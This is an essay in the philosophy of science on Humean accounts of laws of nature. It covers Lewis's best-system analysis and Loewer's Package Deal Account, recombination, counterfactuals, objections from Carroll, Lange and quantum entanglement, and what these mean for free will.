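This all depends on the language of the summary. Suppose "zib" means "belongs to a row coloured exactly like the actual one". "All cells are zib" is shorter than the multiple-of-three rule and allows only one colouring. Lewis saw that the same can be done for the whole world. If a predicate F applies to all and only the things in the actual world, then "Everything is F" is a simple axiom that excludes every other possible world. Every truth follows from it, so every true regularity becomes a law.

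Lewis replied that the basic words of a candidate system must refer to perfectly natural properties. Bas van Fraassen objected that this could leave science unable to discover the laws, and Loewer develops the objection in his 2007 paper. Suppose physicists find a final theory that is true, simple, informative and better than any rival by every standard they use. If its basic words don't refer to perfectly natural properties, some other theory, stated in Lewis's preferred language, may determine the laws, and no experiment would reveal this. Someone could know every particular truth, in every possible language, and still not know which truths were laws.

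A defender of Lewis can reply that realists already accept that we might be wrong about the world in ways we could never detect. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary scepticism is about whether our best theory is true, whereas here the theory is true and physicists are wrong only about which truths are laws. Loewer reasonably asks why science should care which truths are laws if that depends on something physicists could never detect. Another reply is that our words tend to refer to the most natural properties that fit our usage, so the final theory would automatically use the right vocabulary. But Loewer notes that these properties may still not be perfectly natural.

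Barry Loewer's solution is the Package Deal Account, in which the laws and the basic properties are chosen together. Of all the pairs of a possible language and a true theory stated in it, the best is the one that most fully meets the standards of fundamental physics. That theory's theorems include the laws, and the basic properties are those its basic words refer to. Physicists therefore don't have to match a list of properties that metaphysicians have drawn up in advance.

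Without Lewis's restriction, Loewer needs another way to exclude "everything is F". He says it is useless as a scientific theory because nobody could extract any information from it. He requires a theory to be informative about truths that interest scientists, stated in the present language of science or one that develops rationally from it. In 1996 he had suggested giving a system credit for each theorem, especially theorems about the positions and motions of ordinary objects, with less credit for longer proofs. Both proposals are vague, as Loewer admits of the later one, but they capture what is wrong with treating "everything is F" as a law.

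Loewer's *The Package Deal Account of Laws and Properties* (2020) moves further from Lewis by allowing the laws to partly define the basic properties. Loewer adds in the notes that such properties may not recombine freely, so the world might contain necessary connections. These connections would have nothing to do with what makes something a law, so the account is Humean about laws but need not be Humean about properties.

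Loewer (2024), in *Laws of nature and chances*, gives the account its fullest statement and extends it to space-time and chance. In a draft of the introduction, *What Breathes Fire into the Equations?*, he traces the idea of a law to seventeenth-century theology. On that conception, laws systematised events in a few mathematical principles and governed them because God enforced the laws. Loewer thinks that Humeans keep only the systematising, while Armstrong and Maudlin keep the governing and replace God with something else without explaining how it works. He uses this history to make us suspicious of the intuition that laws must govern, though he seems to recognise that an idea's origin does not show that it is false.

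Loewer's account in *Laws of Nature and Chances* allows necessary connections but gives them no role in making laws. Callender (2026), in a review also titled *Laws of Nature and Chances*, sums up Loewer's answer to what makes some propositions laws as "the activity of science". Adlam (2025) reviewed the book in *Bridging the Gap between Humean and Anti-Humean Approaches to Lawhood*, and the bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes Adlam as saying that it contains "compelling ideas about how the philosophy of lawhood might move forward".

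Harjit Bhogal doubts that the package can do everything Lewis wanted from natural properties. According to McKenna's *Hicks, Jaag and Loew's Humean Laws for Human Agents* (2024), Bhogal thinks that Humeans need these properties to characterise the mosaic, to identify the data that a theory should cover, and to fix the language of the axioms. Characterising the mosaic is the hardest of these for Loewer, because if the basic properties come out of the competition between theories, it is unclear what the theories were summarising. Bhogal suggests that Loewer could appeal to the judgement of an ideal observer, but that would weaken the connection with actual science that made the account attractive.

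### Laws as tools for limited agents

Even if Loewer solves the problem of language, a Humean should be able to say why anyone would want the best system. Laws that govern would obviously matter, but it is less obvious why scientists should look for truths that balance simplicity and strength. Loew and colleagues describe "pragmatic Humeans" who answer that laws are useful to creatures like us, who know little, calculate slowly and have to act.

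Suppose someone walking along the row of cells remembers the last three cells but does not know how far along she is. The multiple-of-three rule is stronger than the rule that each cell matches the one three places back, because it allows only one colouring of the row and the matching rule allows eight. But she cannot use the multiple-of-three rule, whereas with the matching rule she can predict the colour of every cell before she reaches it. Judging laws by their usefulness can therefore lead to a different law than judging them by simplicity and strength.

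Chris Dorst has developed a view of this kind, on which the laws belong to the system most useful for prediction. It explains why physics has so many laws about how things change over time. As *How do Laws Produce the Future?* (2024) points out, such laws "get you a lot from a little", because they let us predict the future from a description of a single moment. Craig Callender compares the change to one in ethics. Humeans used to ask which system an ideal observer would prefer, and he thinks they should ask which one an ideal advisor would recommend to us. Thomas Blanchard replies that scientists want explanation as well as prediction, and he proposes a best system that unifies as much as possible.

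Jenann Ismael raises a problem about knowledge that is especially awkward for pragmatic Humeans. If anything can occur next to anything else (free recombination) and the universe may extend indefinitely, the part we have seen could belong to any overall pattern, so a limited agent could never confirm a claim about the laws. She therefore gives up free recombination. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks non-Humeans have a worse problem, since observation shows only what does happen, not what must happen.

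The more common worry is that pragmatic laws depend on us in the wrong way. Lewis already faced a milder version, because simplicity and balance are partly human standards, and it would be absurd if we could change the laws by changing our tastes. Loewer replied in 1996 that we should apply our actual standards to every possible world, so that the laws would have been the same even if our standards had been different. Lewis had already come to regard this remedy as cosmetic by 1994. He hoped instead that nature would be kind, so that one system would be far enough ahead of its rivals to win on any reasonable standard. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* describes this as "what may seem a tremendous kindness of nature".

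Pragmatic Humeans can rely on that hope less than Lewis could, because usefulness depends on the user. A creature that could see the whole row at once would not need the matching rule. Ned Hall accepts this dependence, asking how "the details of our peculiar human situation" could fail to matter if the world itself does not mark some truths as laws. McKenna is more cautious, and complains that these philosophers largely take for granted that facts about how scientists work bear on metaphysical questions about laws.

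Whoever is right, laws' dependence on our standards gives nobody power over events. If our standards changed, we might call different truths laws, but the cells would keep their colours. Suppose that certain laws and the state of the world a century ago entail that a woman orders tea today. If people stopped counting those generalisations as laws, the generalisations would still be true, and together with the past they would still entail that she orders tea. Any Humean defence of free will must therefore rely on the way laws depend on what happens, including what people do, rather than the way they depend on our standards.

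## What makes something possible, or true of what would have happened?

Suppose a woman orders tea. She could have ordered coffee, and if she had, the waiter would have brought it. The mosaic contains the tea and the waiter but no coffee, so a Humean has to explain what makes these claims about coffee true without adding basic facts about what is possible. Lewis had to account for such claims because his programme, as Ismael describes it in *How to Be Humean*, was to give truth conditions for every contingent truth in terms of the mosaic. He did this by comparing the actual mosaic with other possible ones, so he first needed to say which other mosaics are possible.

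### Combining and separating

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that "there is no object, which implies the existence of any other", as long as we consider the objects in themselves. He argued that distinct ideas are separable, so it is possible for one thing to occur without another. Philosophers now call this principle Hume's Dictum. Lewis's version is his principle of recombination, on which a duplicate of someone eating bread could come just before a duplicate of someone starving. On this principle, any two parts of one world also have duplicates that occur apart. Alastair Wilson (2021), in *Plenitude and Recombination*, quotes Lewis's examples. If there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, there could be a dragon and a unicorn side by side. If there could be a talking head attached to a body, there could be one on its own.

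The count of 1,048,576 possible colourings for the row of twenty cells depends on recombination, because it assumes that each cell could be dark or light whatever the others were. If a dark cell by its nature made the next cell light, only the 17,711 colourings without dark neighbours would be possible. For a Humean, all 1,048,576 are possible, and a law fits some of them without making the others impossible.

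The principle needs some qualification, because nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, though red and green are distinct. Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, thinks the core idea survives because, although each thing has exactly one colour, its colour can vary independently of its shape and of the colour and shape of everything else. With three colours and two shapes, two objects can therefore be coloured and shaped in 3² × 2², or 36, ways.

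Recombination also cannot supply every possibility. Lewis accepted that rearranging the ingredients of our world never yields a property that our world lacks, and he did not want to derive five-dimensional space-times from the principle either. Alastair Wilson therefore distinguishes using the principle to generate the full range of possibilities from a stock of ingredients from using it only to rule out necessary connections among whatever there is. Only the second use matters for laws, and the alternatives at issue in free choice, such as ordering coffee, rarely need ingredients that our world lacks.

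### Why accept Hume's Dictum?

Jessica Wilson, a persistent critic of the principle, points out that today's Humeans do not accept Hume's own arguments for it and have not replaced them. She argues that it cannot be defended as true by virtue of what its words mean, or by appeal to intuitions that we have no good reason to doubt. She has also argued that recombination misses some possibilities, such as distinct basic things that occupy the same place.

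Her demand for a reason is serious. We seem able to imagine a massive body that attracts nothing, but Bird or Shoemaker can reply that we are imagining a different property that resembles mass. Anyone who already believes in powers will not accept recombination as a neutral starting point.

Humeans can retreat to a methodological rule. Guigon, in *Structural Parsimony*, offers one that he calls the Humean Solvent: "do not necessarily connect distinct entities beyond necessity". On this rule, a theory should avoid such connections if it can. Humeans then have to show that theories without them can account for laws, chances and counterfactuals, so the rule is only as persuasive as the Humean accounts of these.

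Caulton also defends the principle on practical grounds, since he thinks it helps us decide what a physical theory says there is. For example, if distances between points are basic, we have to add a brute restriction on which distances can occur together, because A cannot be three metres from C if each is one metre from B. Maudlin takes this as a reason to treat the lengths of paths through space as basic instead, since they need no such restriction. The example is awkward for Lewis, whose mosaic has distances as its basic relations. Caulton suspects that if everything basic varies freely, there is no room for further modal facts, though he does not set out to defend Humean laws.

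### Possible worlds without modal realism

Lewis also believed in modal realism, the doctrine that other possible worlds exist just as ours does, as universes with no spatial or temporal connection to ours. IAI's *Infinite possibilities, infinite worlds* reports that it convinced "relatively few other philosophers". Humeans need not accept it, because Humean supervenience concerns what settles the truths about a world like ours, whatever possible worlds may be. Armstrong believed in governing laws and in only one world, yet he too explained possibilities as recombinations of what actually exists.

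If a possible world is a complete and consistent story, we need to know which stories are consistent, and "consistent" looks like a modal word. Modal realism let Lewis avoid this problem by saying that something is possible if it happens in some world. But he still needed to say how many worlds there are. Peter van Inwagen noticed that "every way a world could be is a way that some world is" becomes trivial if ways and worlds are the same things. Lewis agreed that it would hold even if there were only seventeen worlds, so he used recombination to say that there are enough. A Humean who prefers stories can also use recombination, and count a story as possible if it describes some arrangement of local qualities.

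### What the laws allow

Many things that are possible in this broad sense would break the laws of nature. Something is *physically* possible if it is consistent with the laws. Maudlin's *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations* gives the example of a solar system with six planets, which Newton's laws allow whether or not one exists.

Even if determinism is true, events that never happen can be physically possible. The rule that each cell matches the one three places back is deterministic but allows eight colourings, so a dark first cell is physically possible, although the actual first cell is light. There may also be a lawful history in which the woman orders coffee, but if determinism is true, that history differs from ours before she orders. List (2022), in *Special-science counterfactuals*, calls an event "historically inaccessible" when no lawful continuation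 of the actual past contains it.

On the Humean view, what is physically possible depends on the whole of history, because the laws do. Suppose two rows of cells are alike up to cell 12, with every third cell dark. One continues in the same way to the end, so its law is that a cell is dark if and only if its number is a multiple of three, and cell 2 could not have been dark. The other becomes irregular after cell 12, with cells 13, 14, 15, 18 and 20 dark. Suppose its best system includes only the law that every multiple of three is dark. Then cell 2 could have been dark, even though the first twelve cells are the same in both rows.

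In this example, whether an alternative that never happened was possible depends on the later cells. The later cells do not change the earlier ones, since cell 2 is light in both rows. The dependence is still strange if we think that a thing's possibilities belong to it at the time, as anyone who believes in governing laws or powers will say they do.

Bas van Fraassen found a more direct conflict with ordinary judgement, in a case that Maudlin discusses. His example is a Newtonian world that contains only golden spheres in stable orbits, with small iron cubes lying on their surfaces. If every best system included the statement that all and only spheres are gold, that statement would be a law, and a golden cube would be physically impossible. Van Fraassen thinks that there could have been golden cubes, and that with slightly different starting positions the spheres could have collided and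 lost their shape. Maudlin adds that Newton's laws and the initial conditions already account for every fact about this world, so no further law about gold is needed.

A Humean can reply that "gold" and "sphere" are far from basic vocabulary. Defining them in terms of particles would be laborious, so including the statement about gold may reduce simplicity more than it increases strength. This reply may work for the golden cubes, but it does not help with Earman's lone particle, whose uniform motion is easy to state in basic terms. In that case, the Humean has to accept that fewer things are physically possible than Newton's equations allow.

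### The match that nobody struck

Anna stands beside a heap of dry straw in a barn, holding a dry match. She thinks about striking it but puts it away. It seems true that if she had struck it, the barn would have burned down. Philosophers call such a statement a counterfactual.

On Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C, or, by default, if A is impossible. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss 2003) notes that this analysis works whatever possible worlds are. Which of these statements are true then depends on what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected that a world in which somebody presses the nuclear button and the mechanism fails resembles ours far more than one with a nuclear war. In the same way, a world where Anna's match goes out at once seems closer to ours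 than one with a burnt barn.

Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of priorities:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours *exactly* as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the actual laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

Assume that our world is deterministic. Four kinds of world in which Anna strikes the match then compete.

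| World | Violations of our laws | Exact match with our history | Does the barn burn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful: everything obeys our laws | None | None, at any time | Yes |
| Divergence: a few extra neurons fire in Anna's brain just before noon | One small | All times before the neurons fire | Yes |
| Fizzle: the neurons fire, then a second small violation puts out the flame | Two small | All times before the neurons fire | No |
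| Cover-up: the neurons fire, then a huge violation removes every trace of the strike | One small, one huge | Nearly all times | No |

The cover-up world fails on Lewis's top priority, because restoring an exact match would require mending the match head, cooling the box, stilling the sound waves, altering Anna's memory and cancelling the tiny gravitational effects of her moving hand. The lawful world breaks no laws, but since it obeys the same laws as ours and differs from ours at noon, under determinism it differs at every other time too. The fizzle world looks more like ours afterwards than the divergence world does, but the resemblance is only approximate and requires an extra violation. The divergence world is therefore the closest, and in it the barn burns.

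The extra firing of neurons is what Lewis calls a divergence miracle, a small event that violates the actual laws and starts a different course of events. The word "miracle" is misleading, since the event need not break any law of the world where it happens, which has its own mosaic and so its own best system. Lewis later relied on this idea when he argued that we could have acted otherwise.

Dorr (2014), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the problem that miracles are meant to solve. Suppose that determinism is true and Anna did not strike a match. The past and the laws then entail that she did not strike it. Suppose also that if she had struck it, the past and the laws would have been exactly the same, and that whatever follows from truths that would still have held would still have held too. It follows that if she had struck the match, she would not have struck it. Lewis avoids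 this by letting the laws differ slightly. Dorr argues against miracles and explores keeping the laws and letting the past differ microscopically, as Loewer does in a different way. List thinks that many everyday counterfactuals avoid the choice, because history may branch at the level of people and economies even if physics is deterministic.

Divergence worlds depend on recombination, because if brains and matches had to behave as our laws describe, there might be no world that has our exact past and in which a few stray neurons then fire. Jonathan Schaffer takes this as a reason to believe Hume's Dictum, because he thinks the best theory of counterfactuals requires it. Jessica Wilson replies that we can do without such miracles, because a past with slightly different microscopic details could still look much like ours.

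Lewis's ranking does not mention earlier or later. He expected the difference between a fixed past and an open future to come from a fact about our world, that a small event leaves many scattered traces. It takes little to start a new course of events, but an enormous amount to make it match the old one exactly again. The closest worlds therefore share nearly all of our past but depart from our future. They cannot share all of our past because Anna has to reach for the matchbox before noon. Jonathan Bennett raised this point against Lewis, and Pruss illustrates it with a case that covers a longer period. If Al Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president since January.

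Lewis's theory is still in use. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) starts from his ranking, but identifies his assumption of deterministic laws as one obstacle to extending the ranking to quantum theory.

### Elga's egg

The asymmetry fails if a small miracle *after* an event could do as well as one before it. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it often could. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. On Lewis's account, if she had not cracked it, a few neurons would have fired differently just before 8:00 and she would have put the egg back in the fridge. Elga looks for a world in which she never cracks the egg but everything from 8:05 onwards matches ours exactly.

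He starts with the state of our world at 8:05 and runs the laws backwards. The egg gives its heat back to the pan. Vibrations in the metal and waves in the air converge on it at exactly the right moment and throw it upwards, and its shell closes around it. This takes precise coordination among huge numbers of molecules. If he first shifts a few molecules in the pan, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg stays in the pan. Further back in time it cools, and eventually it is rotten.

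From past to future, events in this world run as follows. Rotten slime forms in the pan, slowly becomes fresher and warms up. At 8:05 a tiny miracle moves a few molecules, and from then on everything matches the actual world. Gretta remembers cracking an egg that she never cracked, and her neighbour's videotape shows her doing it. Lewis had assumed that a world without the cracking would contain no traces of it just before 8:05, so that a huge miracle would have to create them. In Elga's world the traces, all of them false, already exist by then, so no huge miracle is needed.

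This world contains only a tiny violation of our laws, and it matches ours exactly throughout the future, just as the divergence world matches ours throughout the past. Lewis's priorities give no reason to think the divergence world is closer, so he cannot conclude that the past would have been the same if Gretta had not cracked the egg. Elga thinks the problem is widespread, since boiling water, shattering glass and milk mixing into coffee are fragile in the same way when they run backwards.

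Pruss accepts the example but calls it a special case, because it concerns the absence of something that happened. Anna's match is the opposite case. Moving a few molecules after noon and running the laws backwards would produce a strange past, but we have no reason to expect a struck match in it. This helps Lewis only a little, however, because when we blame people or regret what we did, we usually ask what would have happened if someone had *not* acted.

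Pruss gives another counterexample, in which Nixon did press the button, a thousand independent devices each stood ready to cut the cable, and Nixon would not have pressed the button if one neuron had failed to fire. If none of the devices had worked, there would have been a nuclear war. But stopping all the devices takes violations of law all along the cable, whereas one tiny violation could stop the neuron from firing and leave no signal for the devices to cut. By Lewis's priorities, the world in which Nixon never presses the button is therefore closer, and there would have been no war. Pruss concludes that the ranking gives the right direction of time only because we usually ask about events that a small earlier change could have brought about.

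This damages Lewis's ranking, but a Humean can change the ranking and still hold that the mosaic settles what would have happened. According to *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2022), the most influential explanation of the asymmetry is now David Albert's, which keeps the low-entropy (highly ordered) beginning of the universe fixed when we consider alternatives. That excludes Elga's world, where disorder grows as we go back in time. Pruss complains that a similar proposal by Douglas Kutach builds in the asymmetry it should explain. The complaint has less force against Albert and Loewer, who have an independent reason to keep the beginning fixed. In the Mentaculus, the low-entropy beginning is a law because including it makes the summary of the world much more informative.

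## Is Humean supervenience true?

Humean supervenience is false if two possible worlds could match in every particular fact but have different laws, and critics have described pairs of worlds that seem to do this. They also argue that laws cannot explain events if the laws depend on those events, and that physicists have found facts about pairs of quantum particles that no arrangement of local qualities could determine. The quantum objection threatens only locality, the claim that the basic qualities belong to points. The other two threaten the Humean account of laws, which matters more for free will.

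### Same events, different laws

Michael Tooley devised the best-known pair of worlds in 1977, and John Carroll later gave it the form that Beebee discusses. In this example, a world contains only X-particles and Y-fields, and no X-particle ever enters a Y-field. The world's one law could seemingly be that all X-particles in Y-fields have spin up, or just as well that they all have spin down. (Measuring a particle's spin along some direction gives either "up" or "down".) The same events would happen under either law, so there seem to be two possible worlds with the same mosaic and different laws.

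On Lewis's account, neither generalisation is a law, because adding it would complicate the system without covering any events. Either could have been a law if it had followed from a more general one about other particles in Y-fields, but this world contains no other particles. Beebee thinks that anyone who finds both worlds possible must be picturing laws as something apart from events that would govern any particle entering a field. Since Humeans deny that such laws exist, the example assumes what it is supposed to prove. Even Armstrong would have to reject it, because he holds that a property exists only if something has it, and nothing in this world has the property of being an X-particle in a Y-field.

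Carroll's Mirror Argument is harder to dismiss, because its law has instances. In one world, five X-particles each pass through a Y-field and acquire spin up, and it is a law that X-particles in Y-fields have spin up. A mirror on a swivel stands beside the path of one particle, *b*. It is turned out of the way, but in its other position it would have deflected *b* before *b* reached the field. A second world is the same except that *b* does not acquire spin up, so the generalisation is false there. Suppose the mirror had been in its other position in both worlds. Then *b* would have missed its field and the other four particles would have acquired spin up, so the two worlds would have had all the same particular facts. Yet Carroll thinks the generalisation would still have been a law in the first world and only accidentally true in the second, because the position of a mirror does not affect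 the laws.

Carroll supports this with the principle that if something physically possible had happened, the laws would still have been laws and non-laws would still not have been laws. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals conflicts with this principle. On his theory, in a deterministic world where Natalie held on to a pen, there would have been a divergence miracle if she had dropped it, and some actual law would not have been a law. Carroll finds this incredible, and writes, "If the match were struck, the laws would be no different." Beebee replies that Carroll's claim is obvious only to someone who already thinks that events depend on laws and not the other way round. She accepts that if the mirror had been turned in the second world, the generalisation would have been a law.

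Somebody might still insist that the two cases differ because *b* would misbehave again if we turned the mirror back in the second one. Beebee points out that this does not follow. The village nearest to a remote farm may be much closer to another village than to the farm. Likewise, the world closest to the one with the turned mirror may be the world where *b* behaves like all the other particles.

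She also denies that governing is part of the meaning of "law." She thinks this idea comes from a comparison with moral laws and the rules of games, which guide people who are able to break them. A cricket rule against bowling faster than 500 miles per hour would be pointless because no one could break it. Nothing can break a law of nature either, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that natural laws control anything.

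These replies show that the examples do not refute Humeanism from premises both sides share, but Humeans still have to accept that the position of a mirror can make a difference to the laws. Lewis makes the same kind of claim about human actions. Anyone who finds the claim about the mirror absurd will hardly accept a similar claim about actions in a defence of free will. Loewer grants that the non-Humean picture feels more natural, but doubts that such feelings are a reliable guide to what is fundamental.

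Maudlin gives a simpler example that relies on physics as well as intuition. In general relativity, matter curves space-time, and a flat, empty space-time obeys the theory. But the same space-time is consistent with special relativity and some other laws of gravity. Bhogal says in *Nomothetic Explanation and Humeanism about Laws of Nature* that Humeans have been too quick to dismiss such cases, because physicists treat an empty world governed by general relativity as different from one governed by special relativity. Under general relativity, the space-time is flat only because it happens to contain no matter, and a massive object would have curved it, whereas under special relativity it could not have been curved.

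Bhogal answers that when physicists ask what is possible, they are asking which histories are logically consistent with a theory, and the theory does not include the philosophical claim that laws depend on the mosaic. So in physics the empty universe counts as two possibilities, even if at most one of them could really have existed. Physicists can learn a lot from such cases. For example, they can see how much air resistance affects a falling feather by considering a world where one small body falls towards a large one in a vacuum, even if that world is too simple for Newton's laws to be its best summary. This is a convincing account of what physicists are doing, but it does not accommodate the intuition that both empty worlds could have existed, which Bhogal thinks a Humean has to reject.

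Dewar and Weatherall, in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, raise a related worry about experiments. An experimenter creates a new situation in one place, and it is unclear why the result should be evidence about a pattern that covers all of history. In reply to a similar complaint by Armstrong, Loewer says that nobody can justify induction without begging the question, whatever laws are. That is true, but someone who believes in governing laws can at least explain why one result is likely to be typical, since the same law holds everywhere. She has to assume this, though, and she can't prove it either.

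### Can a summary explain what it summarises?

Humeans think that events make the laws what they are, yet scientists use laws to explain events. Armstrong argued that this is circular, because the fact that all Fs are Gs consists partly in the fact that the Fs observed so far are Gs, and so cannot explain why those Fs are Gs. Maudlin objects to Lewis's laws in the same way. If they are "what they are in virtue of the Mosaic", they seem unable to explain any part of it.

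Loewer answers that the objection rests on confusing two kinds of explanation. To explain a fact *metaphysically* is to say what it consists in, as when we explain that water is made of H2O molecules. Such an explanation need not involve laws, and what does the explaining exists at the same time as what it explains. To explain an event *scientifically* is usually to show how earlier events and the laws led to it, and the explanation can be probabilistic. For example, the quantum state of a lump of radium makes it likely that the radium will emit alpha particles, but the emission does not consist in its being likely. For a Humean, the mosaic metaphysically explains the laws and the laws scientifically explain parts of the mosaic, so nothing explains itself in either sense.

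Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, replied in 2013 that the two kinds of explanation can join up. Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, restates the principle he used, which philosophers call transitivity. If one fact helps to ground a second, and the second helps to explain a third scientifically, then the first helps to explain the third scientifically. In everyday cases this seems right. A balloon expands because the pressure inside it is greater than the pressure outside. The pressure inside consists in gas molecules striking the rubber, so those impacts help to explain why the balloon expands. Now apply the principle to a flame that burns yellow because somebody has put sodium salt in it:

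1. The fact that this flame burns yellow helps to ground the fact that it is a law that sodium-salted flames burn yellow.
2. That law helps to explain scientifically why this flame burns yellow.
3. So the fact that this flame burns yellow helps to explain itself scientifically.

Since nothing explains itself in this way, Lange concludes that Humeanism about laws is false.

Humeans have replied by rejecting the second step or the principle. Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, argues that the earlier event explains the later one, and that the law only accounts for the connection between them. Hicks adds that explanations are contrastive, meaning that they tell us why one thing happened *rather than* another, and that the contrasts in the argument don't match. The single flame helps make the generalisation true rather than false, whereas the law explains because it is a law rather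 than an accident. Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski, in *Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws*, argue that this reply fails.

Bhogal rejects the transitivity principle and gives a reason why it should work for balloons but not for laws. Metaphysical explanations aim to show the structure of the world, while explanations by laws aim at *unification*, which means reducing the number of things we have to accept separately. Some metaphysical explanations also help to unify. Once we know that a room's temperature consists in the energy of its particles, we no longer need separate laws for heat, so the reduction can form part of a scientific explanation. But breaking a law down into its instances would replace one general pattern with an enormous list of particular facts, including every yellow flame in history, so it has no place in an explanation by laws. Duguid (2021) defends a similar view,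 on which laws explain an event by making it part of a pattern.

This seems a good answer to the 2013 argument, because it explains why the exception is an exception. Lange has responded with a new argument in which every link is metaphysical, so that nobody can object to joining them. Each yellow flame helps to make the generalisation a law rather than an accident, since a generalisation that covers more flames adds more strength to the system. Being a law gives the generalisation its power to explain the colour of a flame. So the colour of this flame helps to give the generalisation its power to explain the colour of this flame. Lange admits that this isn't direct self-explanation, but compares it to defending a rule of reasoning by an argument that relies on the same rule.

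A Humean can accept the conclusion and deny that it is harmful. The circle looks vicious if an event depends on the law that explains it. On the unification view, the event does not depend on the law, because the law only shows us where the event fits. Lange thinks this reply concedes his point. When Newton explained falling bodies and the orbits of planets together, he found one force responsible for both, which is more than fitting them into one pattern. Duguid writes that "Humean laws are not responsible for anything!", and Lange takes this to mean that they do not really explain events.

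The Humean can avoid the circularity, but only with a weaker idea of explanation than many people have. Bhogal notes in *Humeanism about Laws of Nature* that the whole position depends on a different conception of explanation from the one non-Humeans hold. On the Humean conception, the salt and the pattern explain why a flame is yellow, but nothing explains why the mosaic as a whole has such patterns. Non-Humeans claim to explain more, but Loewer thinks they cannot. Maudlin's laws have no location in space and time, and if time is continuous, there is no next state for them to produce. Producing a state also cannot be ordinary causation, because ordinary causation already depends on laws. It is hard to see how such a process would help us understand the flame.

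This dispute bears directly on free will because compatibilists who appeal to Humean laws rely on the same premise about human actions that Lange uses about flames, that each one helps to make the law a law. They cannot use this dependence of laws on actions to defend freedom and then treat it as unimportant when discussing explanation. On the other hand, if Humean laws look poor at explaining because they are not responsible for anything, they also look harmless to freedom, because they are not responsible for what people choose.

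### Two particles with one state

The other objection comes from physics. Suppose two particles are far apart, and someone can measure the spin of each along a vertical direction, *z*, or a horizontal one, *x*. Physicists can prepare the pair in what they call the singlet state or in a triplet state (the one with zero total spin along *z*):

singlet = (up-down − down-up) / √2

triplet = (up-down + down-up) / √2

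Here "up-down" means that the first particle is up along *z* and the second is down. The square of the number in front of each term is its probability, so each combination has a probability of one half in both states, and the two particles never agree along *z*. The difference in sign affects the results only when we measure along another direction. The state "up along *z*" equals (up + down)/√2 along *x*, and "down along *z*" equals (up − down)/√2 along *x*. If we substitute these into the formulas, the terms in which the particles agree along *x* cancel in the singlet state, and those in which they disagree cancel in the triplet state.

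| Measurement | Singlet state | Triplet state |
|---|---|---|
| One particle alone, in any direction | Up half the time | Up half the time |
| Both particles along *z* | Always disagree | Always disagree |
| Both particles along *x* | Always disagree | Always agree |

Each particle on its own is in the same state in both cases, and the particles can be the same distance apart. But the pairs behave differently, so the facts about each particle and the distance between them do not determine the state of the pair. Physicists call particles *entangled* when their individual states do not determine their joint state.

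If each particle had a preset outcome for every possible measurement, that would explain the results in the table, but not the results of measurements along directions at other angles to one another. If the particles also did not influence each other, how closely their results match would have to stay within limits called the Bell inequalities, and Loewer notes that quantum theory violates them.

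Lewis knew about the problem but at first set it aside. He wrote that he was "not ready to take lessons in ontology from quantum physics", at least until physicists had purged it of tales about observing minds that make things jump. Loewer replied that the physicist David Bohm had already developed a version without them. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and the wave function, which represents the quantum state, guides their motion. Lewis later accepted that the thesis needed restating.

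The simplest repair is to add entanglement to the list of basic relations, alongside distance. Weatherson's telepathic pair showed that an extra relation need not create a necessary connection. But Bhogal and Perry point out in *What the Humean Should Say About Entanglement* that the singlet state rules out some combinations of spins for its two particles. If it were compatible with every combination, it would not be the singlet state. A Humean who makes this state basic therefore seems to bring back a necessary connection. She could insist that in some possible world particles in the singlet state give matching results, but then it is hard to see what being in that state amounts to.

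Loewer keeps the basic qualities local by changing the space in which they are located. We need three numbers to give the position of one particle and six to give the positions of two, so a single point in a six-dimensional space can represent where both particles are. For *n* particles, this "configuration space" has 3*n* dimensions. The wave function has a value at every point in it, and Loewer treats these values as local qualities, with a single "world particle" whose location fixes the positions of all the ordinary particles. If this is the fundamental space, everything supervenes on a mosaic again, but the distances Lewis took as basic, and the three-dimensional space we seem to live in, are no longer basic. Loewer compares ordinary objects to shadows. Anna's brain and the match in her hand would both be shadows cast by the same world particle and the same wave function, rather than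 being made of different tiles.

Bhogal and Perry leave the particles in ordinary space and move the wave function into the best system. They allow a system to introduce new words that get their meaning only from their role in the system. In one of their examples, some particles swerve when they enter a certain kind of field and others don't. Two particles that meet bounce off each other if they are of the same sort and destroy each other if they aren't. Some particles never meet a field. Without a new word for the sort that swerves, a system would need an endless definition: particles that have swerved, or have bounced off one that swerved, or have bounced off one that did that, and so on. With the new word, three short laws are enough.

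Bhogal and Perry include the singlet state on the same grounds. Whether two particles are in it depends, as the laws do, on the whole mosaic and not just on those two particles. This preserves the claim that local facts settle everything, but gives up the natural idea that the state of a pair depends only on the pair. It also raises a problem like that of the empty universe. Suppose a pair of particles comes into existence in the singlet state and nobody ever measures their spins. Quantum theory seems to allow another history that differs only in the state of that pair, but Bhogal and Perry have to say that the same mosaic cannot go with both. They acknowledge the problem and reply that Humeans already accept the same consequence for laws.

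Esfeld (2014), in *Quantum Humeanism*, argues that Humean supervenience can be literally true of an entangled world as long as only matter in ordinary space is basic, and that this holds not only on Bohm's theory. Super-Humeanism goes further and removes even mass and charge from the mosaic. Dewar (2016), in *What the Humean cannot say about entanglement*, examines the proposed repairs and finds them all inadequate. The choice between these repairs depends partly on how to interpret quantum theory, which physicists have not agreed on, and partly on whether one would rather give up ordinary space or the idea that two particles have a state of their own. Lewis's original combination of basic qualities at points of ordinary space and a quantum state fixed pair by pair no longer looks tenable.

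### What the free will debate needs

A compatibilist can give up that combination and lose very little. Suppose the particles in a woman's brain are entangled with others on the far side of the galaxy when she orders tea. If determinism is true, the past and the laws still entail that she orders it. If laws are a summary of everything that happens, the summary still includes her order. Neither claim is about points or distances. Beebee argues that Humean laws are no obstacle to freedom, and in the same paper she leaves open whether basic qualities belong to points.

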